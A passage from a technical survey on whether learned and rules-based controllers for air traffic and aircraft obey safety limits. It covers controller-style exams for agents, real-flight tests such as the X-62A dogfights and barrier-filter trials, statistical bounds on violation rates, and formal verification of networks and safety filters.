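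BluebirdDT still simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports. Researchers also have to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand.

### Machine Basic Training

Every new NATS trainee takes a five-month course called Area Basic, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector named Medway. Trainees give instructions by voice to someone who plays the pilots. A UK regulation lists the training requirements, the Civil Aviation Authority groups them by type of control, and NATS assigns each one to a lesson or a test.

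Over a year of workshops with working controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues adapted this course into Machine Basic Training. They started from the 39 objectives that instructors assess in practical exercises and kept four competencies. Safety covers keeping aircraft apart and ensuring they stay apart. Controlling covers the quality and timing of turns, climbs and descents. Planning covers looking ahead, and coordination covers meeting agreements with neighbouring sectors. They left out communication because agents send clearances through software. They also left out human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

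Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees. The exam consists of three half-hour simulations. In each, an instructor watches the agent, gives every competency one of four grades from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides, without a fixed pass mark, whether each competency is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. A small, isolated error is unlikely to cause a failure, but a pattern of errors may.

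Carvell and colleagues also tested whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Randomly shuffled grades gave clearly lower correlations. The instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. A correlation of 0.59 still allows plenty of disagreement about individual runs, so the assessor's review of all three reports is important.

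The exam tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon, neither of which was developed with reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from experts. Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm that represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, tries many variations, and repeatedly builds new ones from those that work best.

The table shows which competencies the assessor graded satisfactory.

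| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had written the exit conditions into the optimisation as a constraint. In January, Hawk missed three exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors, and the assessor noted that it had not tried to make that aircraft circle to lose height. In the individual exercises, Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling because its rules produced techniques that instructors recognised. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

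Hawk's developers then gave exit levels a higher priority and made the agent identify conflicts earlier. In August every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor noted that Hawk was positioning aircraft early to make room for climbs and descents. However, Hawk appears to have taken the same exam twice, since Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exercises. Its developers had read the assessor's comments before the second attempt, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

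The exam also leaves out some conditions of real operations. Developers can switch off the wind if their agent cannot handle it. The exam does not grade communication, which includes managing the radio frequency and combining instructions, so an agent that issues too many instructions could lose fewer marks than a trainee who does the same.

Researchers have built five mature agents with BluebirdDT, using methods that include reinforcement learning. Pepper and colleagues report exam results only for the rules-based and optimisation agents, so these grades are not direct evidence about learned policies.

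### Separation kept but not ensured

Falcon never lost separation in its three exercises, but the assessor graded its safety unsatisfactory because it had not ensured separation in several situations. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, though the assessor listed six failures to ensure it and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk had tried to repair afterwards with new headings.

In a CMDP whose constraint counts only losses of separation, both agents would have had zero cost in these runs. A multiplier method would then lower the penalty weight and let the policy save time by reducing the margins that instructors want. Tightening the limit would not help, because a cost of zero meets every limit. A shield that keeps aircraft in viable states would also have allowed this behaviour whenever a later instruction could still prevent a loss of separation.

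Instead, the cost could test each clearance at the moment the agent issues it. A program would simulate the next $H$ steps with no further instructions, under $m$ sampled combinations of wind, climb rate and pilot delay, and record a cost if the aircraft came too close in any of them. In the notation used earlier for ensured separation,

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_{t+k}(\varnothing,w_i)\notin K \text{ for some } k\le H \text{ and } i\le m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

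If this program agreed with the instructors, Hawk's six failures in three exercises would give an average cost of two per exercise instead of zero. An agent could avoid this cost by issuing no clearances, so the designer would need a second cost for conflicts that the agent leaves unresolved for too long.

BluebirdDT already counts losses of separation and calculates indicators of ensured safety. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop reward functions from expert feedback, train agents on them and have experts assess the resulting behaviour. If instructors failed an agent that had scored well, the reward function would still be missing something.

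### Agent Mallard and the case against learning

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rules-based agent that simulates every plan before acting on it. Mallard is designed for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side of its centreline, so the two lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft that meet the navigation standard stay within 1 mile of their lane, so those in different lanes remain at least 5 miles apart.

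Every few seconds, Mallard takes the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates it up to an hour ahead in BluebirdDT. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilot responses, and also checks what would happen if it lost contact with every aircraft for 15 minutes. This last check comes close to the definition of ensured separation, but it covers only a limited time and the conditions the program samples.

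Mallard sorts encounters into 36 types by vertical movement, heading and relative speed, and has a ranked list of solutions for each type. If the simulation shows two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, for example, Mallard might first send each aircraft to the lane on its left, so that they pass 7 miles apart. It then simulates the whole sector again. If the change creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to solve that one too, and makes up to three such changes in a row. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list, such as a descent for one of the first two aircraft. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft safe. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

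With five solutions per conflict, this search could require up to 156 simulations of the sector, each under several conditions. At 50 times real speed, one simulated hour takes 72 seconds, so Mallard would need a much faster simulation to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Kent and colleagues propose testing several solutions in parallel, but they have not yet collected data on computing time.

Among the obstacles cited to deploying learned policies is that a neural network gives no readable reason for its choices, which makes it hard to verify and trust. Mallard, by contrast, records which conflict it found, which solution it chose and what triggers each clearance. The simulation check could also reject unsafe clearances from a learned policy, as a shield does, because it works whoever proposes the plan. However, a supervising controller still would not know why the policy had chosen a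 clearance.

Another obstacle is that learned policies often make constant small adjustments, which overload pilots and do not suit voice instructions. Kent and colleagues report that action-stacking reduces this problem, but the stacked policy still issued too many instructions when it had to avoid traffic.

Kent and colleagues also object that researchers often have to simplify the environment before several agents can learn in it together. BluebirdDT's training interface partly addresses this by letting a policy learn with realistic traffic and uncertainty. Mallard also relies on simplifications, since it needs fixed lanes, aircraft that comply with their clearances and no severe weather. It treats conflicts in pairs, so it may not be able to handle dense groups of aircraft, whereas Kent and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning has scaled impressively. The two approaches come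 from overlapping groups of researchers, as Carvell, De Ath and Everson co-authored both the Mallard paper and the action-stacking study.

The evidence for Mallard is still preliminary. UK controllers and instructors went through example scenarios and found that its reasoning broadly matched their own. In early tests on a few of the training scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts without causing new ones. At the time of Kent and colleagues' paper, it had not yet gone through the full Machine Basic Training assessment, so it had no grades to compare with Hawk's.

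### SMART in the United States

The FAA's SMART tool, in use since September 2026, plans traffic but does not control it. Kavi and Demirjian (2026) reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that it would start at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, where the FAA could assess how well it helps to avoid delays.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a tool that helps the FAA and airlines agree on routes and departure times before flights leave, and updates its recommendations during the day. The fact sheet says SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", but these are mainly clashes between schedules, routes and capacity, such as too many flights due at one airport in the same hour. They are not the predicted breaches of the separation minimum that a traffic controller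 resolves.

FAA managers decide whether to adopt a recommendation. "Humans will separate airplanes," Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, said in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

It is less clear whether SMART involves learning. The fact sheet says SMART uses AI but does not name a method, and the FAA's announcement of the contract with the developer, Air Space Intelligence, mentions only predictive modelling. Such models may well have learned from past traffic, but neither document describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In any case, SMART makes no separation decisions, so its performance would reveal little about whether a learned controller can follow separation rules.

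Critics of SMART have mostly questioned its scale and purpose. The company's earlier software helped airline dispatchers, and OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports doubts that the technology can be extended to the whole country's airspace. FAA head Bryan Bedford replies that no FAA facility currently has a single view of the entire airspace, and that small early changes to schedules and routes can prevent congestion. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports other critics' view that the $875 million programme will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. Don Beyer, a member of Congress from Virginia, was sceptical about the launch at the Washington airports. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Beyer said in October that a conversation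 with Bedford had eased some of those worries.

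## Tests in real aircraft

The traffic agents Hawk, Falcon and Mallard directed only simulated aircraft. The evidence from real flights comes from policies that steer one aircraft, and it is harder to interpret than a simulator result. A test aircraft also carries an autopilot or flight control computer, often a run-time monitor, and usually a pilot who can switch the policy off. Any of these may be the reason a flight had no breach. If the pilot takes over just before a breach would occur, no violation is recorded, so a violation count means little unless the testers also publish the takeovers.

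### Collision avoidance on a Cessna Caravan

In 2021, a team demonstrated a learned collision avoidance system on a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, describe how they trained it. The policy must steer around one other aircraft, stay at least 1,000 metres from it horizontally, and return to its original route.

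They trained the policy with PPO in a simple two-dimensional simulation. They deliberately made the simulated aircraft less agile than the real one, limiting its turns to 3 degrees a second, although the Caravan can manage 5. At 70 metres a second, this gives a turn radius of about 1,340 metres instead of 800, so the Caravan should be able to follow any turn the policy plans. Each run started with both aircraft on a circle, flying towards its centre, which made a conflict likely. Training took 100 million one-second steps, or about three years of simulated flight.

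The reward was minus 100 for coming too close, minus 10 for staying clear but missing the original route, and plus 100 for staying clear and returning to it. Under this scheme, some risky choices score better on average than safe ones. If each run earns just one of the three scores, an attempt to rejoin the route with a 50% chance of coming too close averages zero, which is better than the minus 10 for staying clear and missing the route. The attempt has the higher average score as long as the chance of coming too close is below 55%.

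On the same assumption, the average score of 75 at the end of training corresponds to a success rate between 77% and 88%, depending on how many of the failures were breaches. In a separate evaluation with over 10,000 random starting conditions, the success rate was 98%. Training runs were set up to produce conflicts, which may explain part of the difference. The remaining 2% may include runs in which the aircraft kept its distance but did not get back to its route, so it isn't a breach rate either. Most failures began with the two aircraft so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still consider the failure rate too high for the system to work without a safety layer.

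The policy planned the Caravan's path, and the existing controller moved the aircraft's controls. When the researchers connected the policy's output directly to the vehicle controller, the mismatch between the simplified and real dynamics caused oscillations. They therefore ran the policy forward inside the training simulation and recorded the resulting path as 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, with the last taken from the original route. Computing a complete plan took less than 60 milliseconds. The controller then followed the plan, correcting errors in position and arrival time. In four high-fidelity simulations, with the other aircraft crossing from either side, approaching head-on or flying the same course, the controller compensated for the differences between the two models.

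A plan of this kind covers 400 seconds and assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on, so a monitor has to keep checking it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the demonstration's setup, in which a second real aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position. The learned planner and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two routes and selected one. Cofer also lists scenarios for the monitor, including a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. The defective network is a useful test because a policy that always behaves well would never cause the monitor to switch to the backup.

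Osipychev and colleagues leave the flight data to a separate paper. They do not give the number of encounters flown, the closest approach or the number of switches to the backup, and they do not describe a pilot's role. Their paper shows that a learned planner can be integrated with a real aircraft, but its evidence on separation comes from simulation.

### Dogfights on the X-62A

The Air Combat Evolution programme put learned policies in more direct control. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began it in 2019 to find out whether pilots could trust autonomous systems in air combat. In 2020 DARPA held a competition between agents flying simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry, in which a high-level policy chose among several others, each trained for a different part of a dogfight. The winning agent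 also beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

The first flights on the X-62A, the modified F-16 later used for the barrier-filter tests, took place in December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four teams flew their own algorithms over several days against simulated opponents. A safety pilot on board could take control. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify. For constrained control, it matters a great deal whether those differences were in speed, turning performance or how close the jet came to its limits.

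In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The Test Pilot School's deputy commandant, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said the tests built up gradually from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly have corrected a wrong turn in that time, so the separation must have depended mainly on what the agent and the other pilot had done earlier.

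Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. Their stick commands still went through the F-16's flight control computer, which keeps the naturally unstable aircraft flyable. The agents received the opponent's data directly, whereas in combat they would have to work it out from radar or cameras. The flights therefore did not test whether an agent keeps its distance when a sensor loses track of the other aircraft.

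Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned from rewards in "billions" of simulations, which at first had no rules against overloading the airframe. Agents could therefore have won early simulations with manoeuvres that would damage a real jet. The developers added rules on structural limits before the live flights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* describes further work to encode safety algorithms, with new flight software sometimes ready within a day. Neither article explains whether the rules were penalties in training, limits on commands or a filter behind the policy, so readers cannot tell which method the flights support.

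Officials' statements about compliance are positive but general. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that it adhered to all training rules. The evidence on takeovers supports these statements, since it shows that the absence of violations was not due to safety pilots stepping in just in time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control during the earlier flights either.

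The articles do not list the norms or say how many engagements tested each one. Officials withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds. The main published figure on separation is the closest approach of 2,000 feet, but readers can't calculate a safety margin from it without knowing the minimum distance allowed.

The number of flights is also a poor measure of how much testing any one policy received. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine differs slightly, placing all 21 flights before the dogfights. Either way, several teams' agents shared the flights, and pilots switched between agents in the air. Engineers learned from this how to revise and test learned controllers quickly, but the 21 flights did not all test one fixed policy. A change that fixes one fault can introduce another,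 so a flight without problems is only indirect evidence about later versions of the software.

### A test pilot against the barrier filter

The Guardrails tests used the same jet but reversed the roles, with a human flying and the software enforcing the rules. Singletary and colleagues tested their filter, which blends the pilot's commands with a backup turn when the aircraft nears a limit, on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including several in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

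| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filtered command stayed within the limit, but the measured load briefly exceeded it |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held, with mild bouncing |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then kept rolling towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned and flew along the fence |
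| Geofence, floor and load factor together | Tried repeatedly to break them during a 10-minute run | The fence and floor held, and the load briefly exceeded its limit |

A passed test point did not always mean that every measurement stayed inside its limit. In three of the tests that Singletary and colleagues plot, the load factor overshot by a fraction of a g. The filter had simply clipped the commanded load $u_z$, on the assumption that the actual load $N_z$ follows it with a lag:

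$$\dot N_z=\frac{u_z-N_z}{\tau_z}$$

Here $\tau_z$ sets how quickly the aircraft responds. Under this equation, the load approaches the command without passing it, so clipping the command also limits the load. The real jet's response is more complicated and can overshoot. The limit was meant to spare the pilot discomfort and avoid triggering other safety systems, and no harm was reported from the small excess. For a hard structural limit, engineers could clip the command at a lower value, such as 3.7 g, or use a better model of the response.

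The altitude test involved a different compromise. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, control switched rapidly back and forth between pilot and filter, and the jet bounced gently up and down. Giving the filter more authority near the limit would reduce this, but the researchers wanted the pilot always to keep some control. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which the filter did not control, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

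Combining the limits left the jet little room to manoeuvre. In one run, it banked to 75 degrees to follow the fence. A level turn at that angle requires a load factor of $1/\cos 75^\circ$, or about 3.9 g, so a 4 g limit leaves almost no margin for pulling up. The jet would have to reduce its bank before it could climb away from the floor, which would widen its turn towards the fence. The successful combined tests are therefore stronger evidence for the filter than the tests of one limit at a time.

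The pilot could have taken over if the filter had failed, and a pilot ended one test by disengaging the filter. This safeguard did not depend on the filter's simplified model, which treats the jet as a point and ignores wind.

These flights are good evidence for the filter, but they do not show how a learned policy would behave behind it. The bouncing at the floor depended on the pilot's inputs as well as the filter, and a policy can change its commands many times a second and press against a limit for a whole flight. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed a limit may still be a harsher test than a policy that seldom approaches one. Molnar and colleagues combined a learned policy with a related barrier filter on a detailed model of this aircraft, but only in simulation.

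*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another while a run-time assurance system enforced a geofence and prevented collisions. A safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. Engineers would test the assurance system with a scripted controller as well as with the network. A script can deliberately fly toward the boundary and repeat the same approach exactly, so engineers could find faults in the assurance system before relying on it to contain the network.

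### A learned controller and a filter on drones

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning and run time assurance together on real hardware, using drones in place of spacecraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, they trained policies to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. A quadrotor in a netted laboratory then reproduced the motion at a reduced scale while cameras tracked its position.

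The policies were trained with PPO, with no safety rules enforced during training. The reward was 0.1 points for each inspected point on the surface, minus 0.1 for each metre per second of velocity change, a measure of fuel use. In operation, a barrier filter kept the centres of the two spacecraft at least 10 metres apart, kept the inspector within a kilometre of the target, and limited its speed, with a stricter limit closer to the target. A separate filter kept the drone from hitting the laboratory walls.

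The researchers flew six configurations in open loop, with the policy and filter taking their inputs from a simulated spacecraft while the drone followed the simulated path. They repeated three of these in closed loop, feeding the drone's measured position and velocity back to the controllers. Seven of the nine runs used a learned policy, but only four of those also used the barrier filter, one of them in closed loop.

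In one open-loop comparison, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The spacecraft used 10 metres per second less velocity change with the filter than without it, but did not inspect all the points. The policy was trained without these limits, and enforcing them changed the spacecraft's orbit.

The clearest violations occurred when the researchers set a conventional controller to fly straight into the target to test whether the filter would stop it. In open loop, the simulated spacecraft stopped at the 10-metre boundary, but the drone crossed it because the filter received the simulated position instead of the drone's. In closed loop, the filter received the drone's position, but both the drone and the simulated spacecraft still crossed the boundary, then hovered around it instead of continuing to the target. A barrier filter should respond this way to a small disturbance,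 but the crossing still violates a rule that forbids any approach within 10 metres.

These errors look larger than they were because 1 metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in space. The boundary was only about 15 centimetres from the target's centre in the laboratory, and a drone that drifted 3 centimetres off its path was almost 2 metres off in the simulated mission.

In closed loop, noisy measurements also affected the learned policy, which constantly changed its thrust commands in response to small errors. It also made decisions at least 25 times as often as in training, where each step lasted 10 seconds. After one orbit, the unfiltered policy drifted towards a wall, and the laboratory filter had to intervene. Much the same happened in the one closed-loop run with both the policy and the barrier filter. The barrier filter had no rule about the wall, so the run would have ended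 in a crash without the laboratory filter. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that a different scale would have kept the path away from the wall, and that a barrier designed for disturbances could prevent breaches of the 10-metre limit.

### Flights since the dogfights

More recent flight tests add evidence about how well learned controllers transfer from simulation to real aircraft, but less about how they follow rules. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned controller for a small aircraft that pursues a target. Early flights were difficult, and the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the system that locates the target was at fault. They therefore supplied the coordinates of a virtual target and flew six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one. The policy could intercept virtual targets, and its flight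 resembled the simulation.

The policy's faults also carried over to the real aircraft. In simulation, an engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target, so the policy had no training in what to do next. In three of the six stationary engagements, the real aircraft flew past the target and turned back aggressively to find it again. A policy can make its most extreme manoeuvres just after the situation it trained for has ended, which is a reason to keep limits on load and bank active for the whole flight.

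The rudder oscillated heavily as well. In earlier flights, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. The Caravan team also saw oscillations when it connected its policy directly to the controller, and the drone's thrust chattered in closed loop. The vehicles and policies differed, but each policy made rapid corrections that the reward had not discouraged enough. Such corrections can break a limit on how fast an aircraft's controls may move, even if the flight path stays safe.

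In February 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-42A combat jet flew for four hours under mission autonomy software, with a human operator on the ground, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Collins Aerospace autonomy software completes successful test flight on uncrewed combat aircraft*. Such software can follow hand-written rules rather than a learned policy, so the length of the flight is not evidence that a learned policy obeyed limits.

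The four main tests compare as follows:

| Test | Learned policy | Enforced rules | Published violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravan, 2021 | Planned waypoints for a conventional controller | Horizontal separation, 1,000 metres in training | No flight count in the 2023 paper |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Controlled stick, rudder and throttle | Structural limits and norms for safe flight | Officials report none, without the number of trials |
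| X-62A Guardrails, 2024 | None; a human flew | Load factor, altitude and geofence | None reported for altitude or geofence; small load-factor overshoots in three plotted tests |
| Drone inspection, 2024 | Controlled simulated thrust in seven of nine runs | Distance and speed limits, in six of nine runs | No total; the 10-metre boundary was crossed in both runs with the collision-seeking controller |

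## Proof, statistics and certification

Officials reported no violations in the X-62A dogfights but did not publish the number of engagements, which is needed to estimate how high the true violation rate could be.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a policy breaks a rule in a fraction $p$ of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of $p$ for which this chance is only 5%:

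$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller completes $n$ independent test runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about $3/n$. The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded. After 100 clean runs, the limit is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, about one in 20 series of 100 runs would still contain no violation.

These test results are weak evidence by aviation's standards. The policy that Pang and colleagues trained kept all its aircraft apart in 100 runs among storms, which is compatible with a loss of separation in 3 runs out of 100. The helicopter-refuelling policy had to keep the risk of overshooting the drogue to 1% or less. Its 100 clean dockings could not demonstrate that even for the simplified model, because it takes 299 clean runs to bring the 95% upper confidence limit below 1%. Violations raise this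 limit, as the 3 in the formula (3 divided by the number of runs) becomes 4.7 after one violation and 6.3 after two. The stacked policy of Carvell and colleagues had one loss of separation in 100 runs, so its true rate could be almost 5%.

For airliners, the usual target is less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this through testing alone, testers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* mentions "hundreds of billions of hours" of testing, but it cites a study of how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover, so the figure isn't an estimate for aircraft.

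The formula also assumes that every run tests the same policy under the conditions of real use. If developers revise the policy, as they did between the X-62A's flights, the count of runs restarts from zero. If they fix a fault and repeat the scenarios that exposed it, passing shows that the fix worked in those scenarios but not how the policy performs in others. Eight aircraft in one simulated sector don't count as eight independent trials, because they share traffic and wind.

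### Simulating rare failures

A simulator that runs at 50 times real speed, as BluebirdDT does for one sector, could produce 3 billion hours in 250 days on 10,000 computers. Nearly all of those hours would be uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by making difficult conditions more common and then correcting for the change. If $f(x)$ is the normal probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ the raised one, the estimated violation rate is

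$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{violation in run } i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a pilot responds very slowly in one run out of 10,000, and the policy loses separation in 2% of those runs and in no other runs. The true rate of loss is 2 in a million, so ordinary simulation would need 500,000 runs to produce one loss on average. If the tester makes the response slow in half of the runs, 1,000 runs will contain about 500 slow responses and 10 losses. Each loss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is $10\times0.0002/1{,}000$, which is also 2 in a million.

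Another method, splitting, estimates the probability of a failure in stages. The simulator saves its state whenever two converging aircraft come within, say, 20 miles of each other. It restarts many copies from those states with fresh winds and delays, saves the ones that come within 15 miles, and repeats the process at shorter distances until some breach the minimum separation. If one copy in ten reaches the next stage each time, six stages give an estimated probability of one in a million from about 6,000 short runs.

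Both methods depend on the simulator's probabilities. If slow responses occur in one run out of 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation cannot reveal the error. A condition that the model leaves out has a simulated probability of zero, however often the tester samples. The refuelling policy failed in this way when it moved from the simplified helicopter model to the full one.

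The tester also has to guess which conditions are difficult. A learned policy may fail in encounters that look easy to an engineer. A test that concentrates on storms and slow pilots would then sample those encounters less often than ordinary simulation does.

### Verifying a trained network

Formal verification covers every input in a stated region instead of a sample. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, give the standard form of the question. For a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs, the verifier has to establish that

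$$P(x)\Rightarrow Q(N(x))\quad\text{for every input } x$$

For a collision avoidance network, $P$ might be that another aircraft is converging from the right, 3 to 5 miles away, and $Q$ that the network does not command a right turn. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies $P$ but violates $Q$. Any such input gives engineers a failure they can reproduce, while a proof that none exists means the property holds for every input that satisfies $P$.

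The search is hard because a network behaves differently in different parts of the region. In a ReLU network, a common design, each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Forty neurons with two cases each give about a trillion combinations. A verifier can rule out most of them in large groups, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays efficient for every network as networks grow.

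A proof of this kind concerns a single decision, as in the checks that Corsi and colleagues ran on their robot's turning rules. Proving that an aircraft never loses separation means covering the whole loop, in which the network chooses a command, the aircraft moves, and the network chooses again. Verifying twelve steps takes twelve copies of the network, linked by the equations of motion. To keep the calculation manageable, verifiers often enclose the reachable states in a larger, simpler set. The excess grows with each step, until the set includes losses of separation that could not occur in a real flight and the proof fails.

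Mandal and colleagues attempted a closed-loop proof for a simulated spacecraft docking with another in two dimensions. They began with an existing network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow and, in many regions, found counterexamples for every number of steps they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 0.7 metres from its target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps.

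They then redesigned the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut each hidden layer to 20 neurons, switched to ReLU, removed the inputs for speed and the speed limit, and changed the reward to favour a more direct approach. They also started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

Mandal and colleagues checked whether, after some number of steps $k$, either the distance to the target or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. Since speed can't keep falling forever, the spacecraft must eventually start moving towards the target. They divided a region of 50 by 50 metres, with velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, into 71 parts. The verifier proved the property in all of them, with $k$ between 1 and 12, and the slowest part took 72 minutes. This doesn't prove that the spacecraft arrives, because it could approach, drift away and approach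 again. They left the proof of arrival to future work.

A second method did prove arrival, as well as compliance with a speed limit that tightens near the target. It trains another network, $V$, alongside the controller as a certificate. $V$ must be at most $\beta$ at every starting state and at least $\alpha$, a larger number, in every unsafe state. Outside the target region, whenever $V$ is at most $\beta$, it must also fall by at least $\epsilon$ at each step:

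$$V(x_t)-V(x_{t+1})\ge\epsilon$$

The spacecraft starts with $V$ no higher than $\beta$, and $V$ then only falls, so $V$ never reaches $\alpha$. Because $V$ also has a lowest possible value, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must reach the target. Whenever the verifier found a state that broke one of these conditions, the researchers added it to the training data and trained again. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that they needed a second method because counterexamples to the $k$-step properties clustered close to the target, where the spacecraft has to make elaborate manoeuvres.

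Other attempts at verification failed. When the researchers divided the states into a grid, they kept finding loops of cells that the spacecraft might circle through, even with smaller cells. They also tried describing the position by distance and angle, which simplified the property but made the equations of motion highly nonlinear. The standard docking equations are linear and have only four state variables, whereas an aircraft has more variables and the forces on it do not vary linearly with speed and angle of attack.

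Later work still points to a gap between what can be proved about single decisions and about whole flights. The verifier that Corsi and colleagues used in 2025 sometimes ran out of time or memory even when checking a rule about a single decision by a small network. In their November 2026 book, Emami and colleagues write that closed-loop stability has often lacked a solid mathematical basis for neural controllers designed without a model of the aircraft.

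### Verifying the filter instead

A safety filter allows a different kind of proof. Let $F(x,u)$ be the command that the filter passes on when a policy proposes $u$ in state $x$, and let $f$ give the next state under disturbance $w$. The claim to prove is

$$f\big(x,F(x,u),w\big)\in S\quad\text{for all } x\in S,\ \text{all } u\ \text{and all } w\in W$$

The network does not appear in this formula. Since $u$ covers every command that any policy might propose, the proof is no harder for a larger network. Engineers can also retrain the policy without repeating the proof, whereas a proof about the network itself applies only to one set of weights.

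The filter's proof also covers less, because it does not establish that the aircraft will reach its exit level or stay within a budget of instructions. If $S$ contained no rule about fuel, a filter that kept an aircraft circling until it ran out of fuel would satisfy the formula. Like the closed-loop proof for the network, the filter's proof holds only if $f$ and $W$ describe the real aircraft, and it assumes the filter receives the correct state on time.

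### The Have Leash hazard analysis

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* uses hazard analysis to examine such assumptions for the hypothetical Have Leash formation flight. The aircraft would have an envelope monitor in addition to the filter and the safety pilot. The monitor would hand control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits such as those on load factor or roll rate.

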